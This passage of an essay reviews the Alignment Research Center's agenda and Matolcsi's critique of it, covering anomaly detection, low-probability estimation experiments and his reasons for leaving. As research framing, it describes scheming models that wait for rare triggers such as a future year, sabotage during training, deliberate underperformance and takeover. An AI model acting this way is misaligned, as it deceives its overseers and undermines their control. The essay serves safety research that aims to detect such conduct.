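Whether the attack counts as an anomaly depends on how finely the algorithm distinguishes reasons. In ARC's paperclip example, the mechanism behind the model's answers changes after deployment. But a definition of normal reasons narrow enough to register the change might also flag the nanobot defence. A broader definition would avoid those false alarms but might miss the attack. The model might also have taken small, unnoticed subversive actions during training, in which case the examples of normal behaviour would already include some sabotage. Matolcsi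 thought there might be a suitable definition, but he never understood why ARC believed there had to be one.

ARC has not answered this objection with an algorithm. Winer's 2026 overview for ARC lists MAD as an optional part of the plan. He wrote that he "can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work" and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, because a working version would deal with both scheming and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). But ARC had mostly set MAD aside while it tried to understand why models perform well at all.

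In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano likewise says that ARC has not recently spent much time on using the causes of a model's behaviour to define better loss functions. He expects that finding explanations will be the harder part.

### Estimating risk on real inputs

Matolcsi had more hope for mechanistic anomaly detection than for low probability estimation, because he thought the work might at least produce some useful detection techniques. ARC has instead made estimation the centre of its plan.

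Every risk estimate applies to some range of inputs, and the range that matters most in practice is what people will actually send to the model. Matolcsi imagines an explanation showing that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, the chance that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, the chance is 2 in 10,000, 25 million times higher.

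Two examples of each property are too few to measure how the properties are related. Explaining the model more thoroughly might not help either, because the relationship depends on the people who write prompts. ARC held that it only needed to detect correlations the model had learned. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but this limit makes the estimate much less useful for predicting ordinary misbehaviour. He expected that in most cases nothing in the model would represent how often users will provoke it.

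The estimate would not need to match the true risk if developers used it only as a score to lower in training. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, which shares its title with Matolcsi's third post, Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might struggle to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, because the model could notice a wrong detail such as the president's name. But they could describe a range of newspapers that vary the name and other details at random, and hope that some would convince the model.

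The estimator might then find three neurons that each detect one of these details, and infer that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. Training could then remove that behaviour.

Matolcsi thought this direction was promising, even with much simpler tools than ARC had in mind, but he had doubts about the ambitious version. It is hard to describe a complicated range of inputs that are all realistic, and harder to guess which range might contain a trigger. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, or training might lower the estimate without lowering the risk. A scheming model could also wait for a signal so rare that it would have almost no probability in any range the testers construct. ARC acknowledged this last problem but had no solution in 2025, and the researcher who commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* counted it among the most serious objections.

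### What the model itself "knows"

Matolcsi's biggest worry was that low probability estimation (LPE) might not work at all. His example is estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, replies with at least 100 words, ending in a threat to kill the user. A reply could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he did not see how anyone could add up their probabilities.

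ARC usually replied that it didn't need an accurate figure, only one that reflects the probability "as well as the model does". Matolcsi considered two meanings of this phrase. First, it could refer to probabilities that training has built into the model because they affect its performance. Researchers at ARC sometimes described these as the probabilities known to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure. After more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what this would mean for the ChatGPT question.

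The phrase could also refer to a probability that the model uses in its own planning. A scheming model waiting for a signal must have some estimate of how likely the signal is. Extracting that estimate would be very useful, but doing so is the problem ARC started with, eliciting latent knowledge. The estimate would be present in the model's activations while it plans, so Matolcsi saw no reason why following a whole range of inputs through the network would help find it.

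The matching sampling principle later gave ARC an exact standard, but one that is easy to meet for rare events. If an event has probability p, the average squared error of an estimate from N random samples is about p/N. Always answering zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. An estimator could therefore match the accuracy of N samples while reporting no risk. To be useful for LPE, it has to do better than always answering zero.

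### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a method based on ARC's ideas. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters and English words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. They then chose tokens, usually 256, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method they compared roughly 65,000 runs of the model per estimate.

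ARC's method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the model's final step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent, so it can combine the first part of any record with the second part of any other. About 65,000 records then give 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick counts the relevant ones without checking each one. Suppose a token appears only when both parts have unusual values, each occurring once in 30,000 runs. If the parts are independent, the token appears about once in 900 million runs. A sample of 65,000 runs would almost certainly miss it, but around five of the combinations should produce it.

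The main competing method was importance sampling, which favors inputs that make the output token more likely and then corrects for this. If it samples an input 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, it gives each result a thousandth of the usual weight. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately, while the other moves from one whole input to another, so it can find combinations of input tokens that together make the output token more likely.

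Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores zero, one that is ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores about 6.7. Ordinary sampling would almost never observe the event, so they represented it by the best constant guess. Their average scores were as follows, with lower scores being better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
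|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess (ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD did better than ordinary sampling on all three models but worse than both versions of importance sampling. Many more samples helped only up to a point, and QLD still did worse than importance sampling. The limit was therefore the presumption of independence, since more samples would have fixed a shortage of data. Matolcsi, who is thanked in the paper for theoretical contributions, called this a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one.

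ARC had reason to keep looking for alternatives, because importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the event, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but estimating the code's probability is easy if one treats the codes as random.

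Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the ranking of methods also depends on how they are scored. Many of the original methods' estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula cannot handle. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

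Parulekar and Liu also tested their own method, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common steps. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat QLD on two of the three models and tied on the third. QLD did better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, as they might in a check for catastrophic risk. This makes ARC's 2024 result look less bad, but QLD's advantage here comes from a bias towards high estimates and is weak evidence that QLD captures why a model produces a rare output. QLD uses only the last layer's activations, which it gets by running the model on samples.

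### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC got a stronger result on a simpler kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The weights were random, and the inputs were drawn at random from a bell curve. The task was to estimate a given network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

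Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the covariance propagation described earlier. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. For example, a ReLU produces a lopsided distribution, and third-order cumulants measure the lopsidedness.

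The method updates these numbers layer by layer, up to a chosen order K. The update for a layer's weights follows directly from the rules for cumulants. The method approximates the nonlinear function with a series of polynomials, dropping the later terms. In a network with n neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so with K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error by a factor of about eight. Storing every third-order cumulant would take n³ numbers, but a more compact form takes about n² and requires much less computation.

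For networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinear functions, Wu and colleagues proved that the method can reach a sufficiently small target error n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. They also tested it on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. It beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and typically by 10 to 100, sometimes more, with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The theory predicts that a wider network would restore the advantage, but it is unknown whether any such method can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

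The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer networks to output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, ordinary sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tested until the probability was almost 10,000 times lower.

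This is good evidence that a calculation from the weights can estimate events that sampling would miss, something QLD had not shown. It doesn't answer Matolcsi's objection about trained models, because the method depends on the weights being random. A schemer's trigger would be a structure created by training, which the method could easily miss.

Wu and colleagues also tried to use the estimates for training by teaching a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights were no longer random.

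The inputs were also much simpler than real ones. They followed a bell curve, which describes their distribution completely, so the researchers didn't have to learn how an input's properties relate to each other. That information was missing from Matolcsi's example of the three properties.

ARC has since started a public contest to improve its estimators, again for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers unnecessary. Those goals include explaining models trained on real data well enough that researchers can answer questions they can't answer by sampling.

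## The posts as public self-critique

Matolcsi volunteered to write about ARC's plan and its obstacles shortly after he joined. He had noticed that nobody had written down many of the key questions the group was working on, so outsiders, including potential job applicants, knew little about its research. ARC supported the idea, and he began drafting more than a year before he published anything.

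Matolcsi kept putting off writing a description of ARC's overall plan. He wanted Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood the plan best, to both accept it as accurate, and he never felt able to write one that they would. In the first post he apologised for the delay, which he thought was a big part of the reason ARC had published so little about the plan. After he left ARC, he saw no point in waiting, because his understanding could only get worse as his memory faded and ARC's ideas changed without him.

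Matolcsi warned readers that the posts probably contained some serious misrepresentations. He said that where he wrote that ARC had no solution to a problem, someone there might have one he hadn't understood. But he was fairly sure that no simple and compelling solution existed, because he would have picked it up in a year of long conversations.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommended the posts on its blog and suggested that readers start with one of its own introductions to the plan. It did not answer the objections there, but individual researchers answered them in the comments. One of these researchers wrote that the series did a good job of describing the plan, the common objections, ARC's usual responses and why Matolcsi found them unconvincing. This comment is the best evidence that the posts are broadly accurate, because it comes from somebody who knew the plan well and still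 believed in it.

### Why he stayed for 15 months

In the first post, Matolcsi wrote that he had become very sceptical by the time he left, and he used similar words in the introduction to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He soon corrected this in a LessWrong note, *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, saying that he had been very sceptical from the beginning, for largely the same reasons he gave in the posts.

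At first Matolcsi told himself he should stay a little longer, because either ARC would convince him or he would show that the plan didn't work and free a group of smart people to do something else. He still thinks this was somewhat reasonable at the time, though already partly an excuse. After half a year, he and Christiano and Xu were repeating the same arguments, and neither side could convince the other. Two months later, some friends visited him in California and noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He was afraid they would see how crazy it was. He thinks he should have quit then, but he stayed for another seven months.

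Matolcsi blames this largely on cowardice. He was afraid he would find nothing else to do, because he thought of himself as a mathematician, was bad at coding, and saw even less promise in the few other places where a mathematician could work on AI safety. But after he spent his afternoons reading more widely about AI safety and applied for jobs, he received offers from the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute. He took the job at the AI Office and later wrote that he enjoyed it more than any research job he had held.

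Matolcsi did not blame ARC, which he called a very good workplace with kind colleagues who were receptive to his doubts. He wrote that he had really enjoyed working there, apart from the guilt of thinking his work was useless. He also did not accuse those who stayed of cowardice. Some of them rated ARC's chances more highly than he did, and others worked on narrower questions, where he thought it could be reasonable to trust colleagues about the overall plan.

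The correction makes the posts weaker evidence against the plan. Matolcsi was already a sceptic when he joined the plan's main advocates, and in 15 months they failed to persuade him. A reader of the first post alone might think that he had believed in the plan and become a sceptic after a year of getting to know it well. His continued scepticism still counts for something, because he had every opportunity to hear the advocates' best answers and strong reasons to want to believe them.

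Matolcsi advised others in the same position to consider leaving. One commenter supported this with a randomised experiment in which people facing a hard decision let a coin toss help them choose. Those whose toss came up in favour of a change were much more likely to make it, and they were happier six months later. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all of the measured effect came from two decisions, quitting a job and ending a relationship, and that the participants had reported their own happiness. Quitting a job is the relevant decision here, but the experiment measured how people felt after a change, and Matolcsi's main concern was whether his work was useful.

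### Basics or finer details

Matolcsi thought his posts showed that either ARC's research direction was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of the very basics after more than a year of trying. An ARC colleague replied that if the fault was Matolcsi's, he was missing some of the finer details. The posts' objections were already a few layers deep in the argument, and the two had gone deeper in discussions that January. The colleague took no position on whether the objections were fatal, but thought nobody could tell without examining those details.

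Matolcsi answered that he got lost much earlier. When he described the research to friends who knew nothing about it, within minutes they usually asked a question he couldn't answer. Besides the questions above about what a model "knows" and about delegated tampering, they asked what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and what kind of mathematical object such an argument would be.

Matolcsi had spent most of his time at ARC asking Christiano and Xu variations of these questions. Their answers sounded convincing, but when he thought them through later in his room, he found that he hadn't understood them. He joked that ARC should have replaced him with a rock that had "Isn't this clearly impossible?" written on it. He could not tell whether he was bad at following sound arguments or whether people better at arguing than he was were deluding themselves.

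A third possibility is that ARC had not settled its answers. The researcher who replied to the first post in 2026 acknowledged that ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025" of how the search for explanations would decide what mattered. That would make it much less surprising that Matolcsi couldn't reproduce the answers he heard. ARC later rebuilt its plan around a new account of what an explanation has to do, which also supports his narrower point that these questions were basic.

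His friends' question about what an explanation is came up again in August 2026, when a commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what ARC's explanation of a chess program would look like if no human could read it. ARC again replied that researchers could use it to calculate the program's chance of winning more efficiently than by playing games.

If the program sometimes chose to play badly, its calculated chance of winning would be lower in those games, even though the explanation would never contain the statement that it wasn't trying. This is because the explanation has to include whatever mechanism makes trying matter. Researchers could similarly estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and this probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. ARC acknowledged that this method would miss takeovers that investigators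 couldn't recognise, and that handling them would need philosophical work it had not finished.

An outsider who asks what an explanation is for can now get a definite answer, though it describes only what an explanation should achieve. Matolcsi could not give such an answer while he worked at ARC.

### How likely the plan is to work

Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at about 0 per cent. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The team studying tiny networks was laying bricks in Liverpool, while the team discussing how to use explanations was building the road in New York, although nobody knew what the explanations would look like.

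Matolcsi knew that putting the chance of success at 0 per cent might sound overconfident, but he refused to raise the figure just to seem modest. The stakes are so high that even a small chance would seem to oblige him to work at ARC. He called this Pascal-mugging himself, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over one's wallet.

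This is a good reason not to base a career on a number chosen out of politeness, but it isn't evidence that the true chance is close to zero. Matolcsi also didn't need this argument to justify leaving. Other AI safety work has the same stakes, so he could have given ARC a 1 per cent chance and still left for a project he thought more likely to help.

He also gave ARC a decent chance of producing something useful along the way, comparable to sparse autoencoders, a tool from mechanistic interpretability research that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler parts. If ARC produced only results of that kind, he thought people should judge it by the same standards as other interpretability researchers. Most of them have no specific plan for solving alignment, and he thought ARC deserved credit for having one.

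Matolcsi says his colleagues usually gave ARC's ambitious 2025 plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and he agreed that those odds would make the project clearly worth working on. When Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, he gave an estimate of about 10 per cent. This was for a rebuilt plan with more specific goals and a time limit, so his estimate doesn't show that ARC had become less optimistic.

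Christiano also explained why he thought a 10 per cent chance was worth taking. He sees ARC as a backup in case existing ways of aligning and controlling AI stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he considers 20 to 30 per cent likely. He gives less than even odds to the claim he considers riskiest, that finding an explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself.

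He estimates that a few years of ARC's work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If nearly all of that reduction comes from the one-in-ten chance of full success, full success would have to remove about a fifth of the risk, counting only the reduction that depends on ARC doing the work now. At Matolcsi's odds of success, almost all of the remaining benefit would come from the work's by-products.

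Christiano himself named one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle be good enough, but that developers will still lose control because they apply them badly. In that case, a researcher might do more good by improving those methods.

This disagreement may not last long. Christiano wrote that ARC was now making a specific bet that could be proved wrong, and that if it was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. A commenter was confident that the plan would fail, and the reply was that it might well. Matolcsi had no such deadline in 2025, when one of his main complaints was that the plan was too vague to test.

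### The value of a critique by someone who has left

Outsiders gained most from the posts. They could read the plan, the objections and ARC's usual answers in one place, from Matolcsi, who had heard those answers many times. An outside critic would probably have spent much of the series on objections ARC had already addressed. People considering a job at ARC could learn what they would be asked to believe, and decide whether they agreed, before moving to California.

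The posts gave ARC a description of its plan written by someone else and a list of the points on which a well-informed mathematician remained unconvinced. Their clearest effect was in the comments, where one ARC researcher moved towards Matolcsi's view on empirical regularities. No source shows that the posts caused ARC to rebuild its plan later. ARC researcher Neyman attributes most of its progress in 2025 to the new and more specific goal of outperforming random sampling.

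Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, gives a more general argument for this kind of openness. He thinks early AI safety researchers paid too little attention to the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. Some later changed their minds about a pause but did not publicly acknowledge the original mistake, so Dai holds them partly responsible when others repeat it. On this argument, Matolcsi's note about why he stayed may be as useful as his technical posts, because many researchers who will never work on heuristic explanations could easily spend a year on a project they don't believe in.

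It is hard to say how unusual Matolcsi's public self-critique is. In another thread on his LessWrong page, a commenter had recently seen a lot of repentance among people in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, but could think of only one past or present leader who had said openly that their work might have done more harm than good. That is one person's impression, but psychologists have studied self-correction more systematically. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) reports the findings of a Loss-of-Confidence Project. Matolcsi's case differs from withdrawing a published result because his doubts were about a plan for future research.

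After leaving ARC, Matolcsi no longer needed Christiano and Xu to approve of his description of its agenda, so he could publish one. But he could not check it against their current thinking, and he may have been wrong about parts of the agenda from the start. He was also explaining why he had left a job that embarrassed him, which could have made the agenda look worse to him than it was. He repeatedly warns about the limits of his understanding, which helps readers allow for these problems, but they still can't tell which of his objections rest on a misunderstanding.

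The posts also went out of date quickly. ARC wrote in 2026 that its technical agenda had "developed quite a bit" over about 15 months. The posts describe capacity allocation as central and hardly mention the standard ARC uses today. The 2026 reply helps because new readers are likely to see it directly under the first post. Matolcsi is unlikely to revise the series, since he has said he no longer follows the work closely enough, so keeping the account current depends on ARC.
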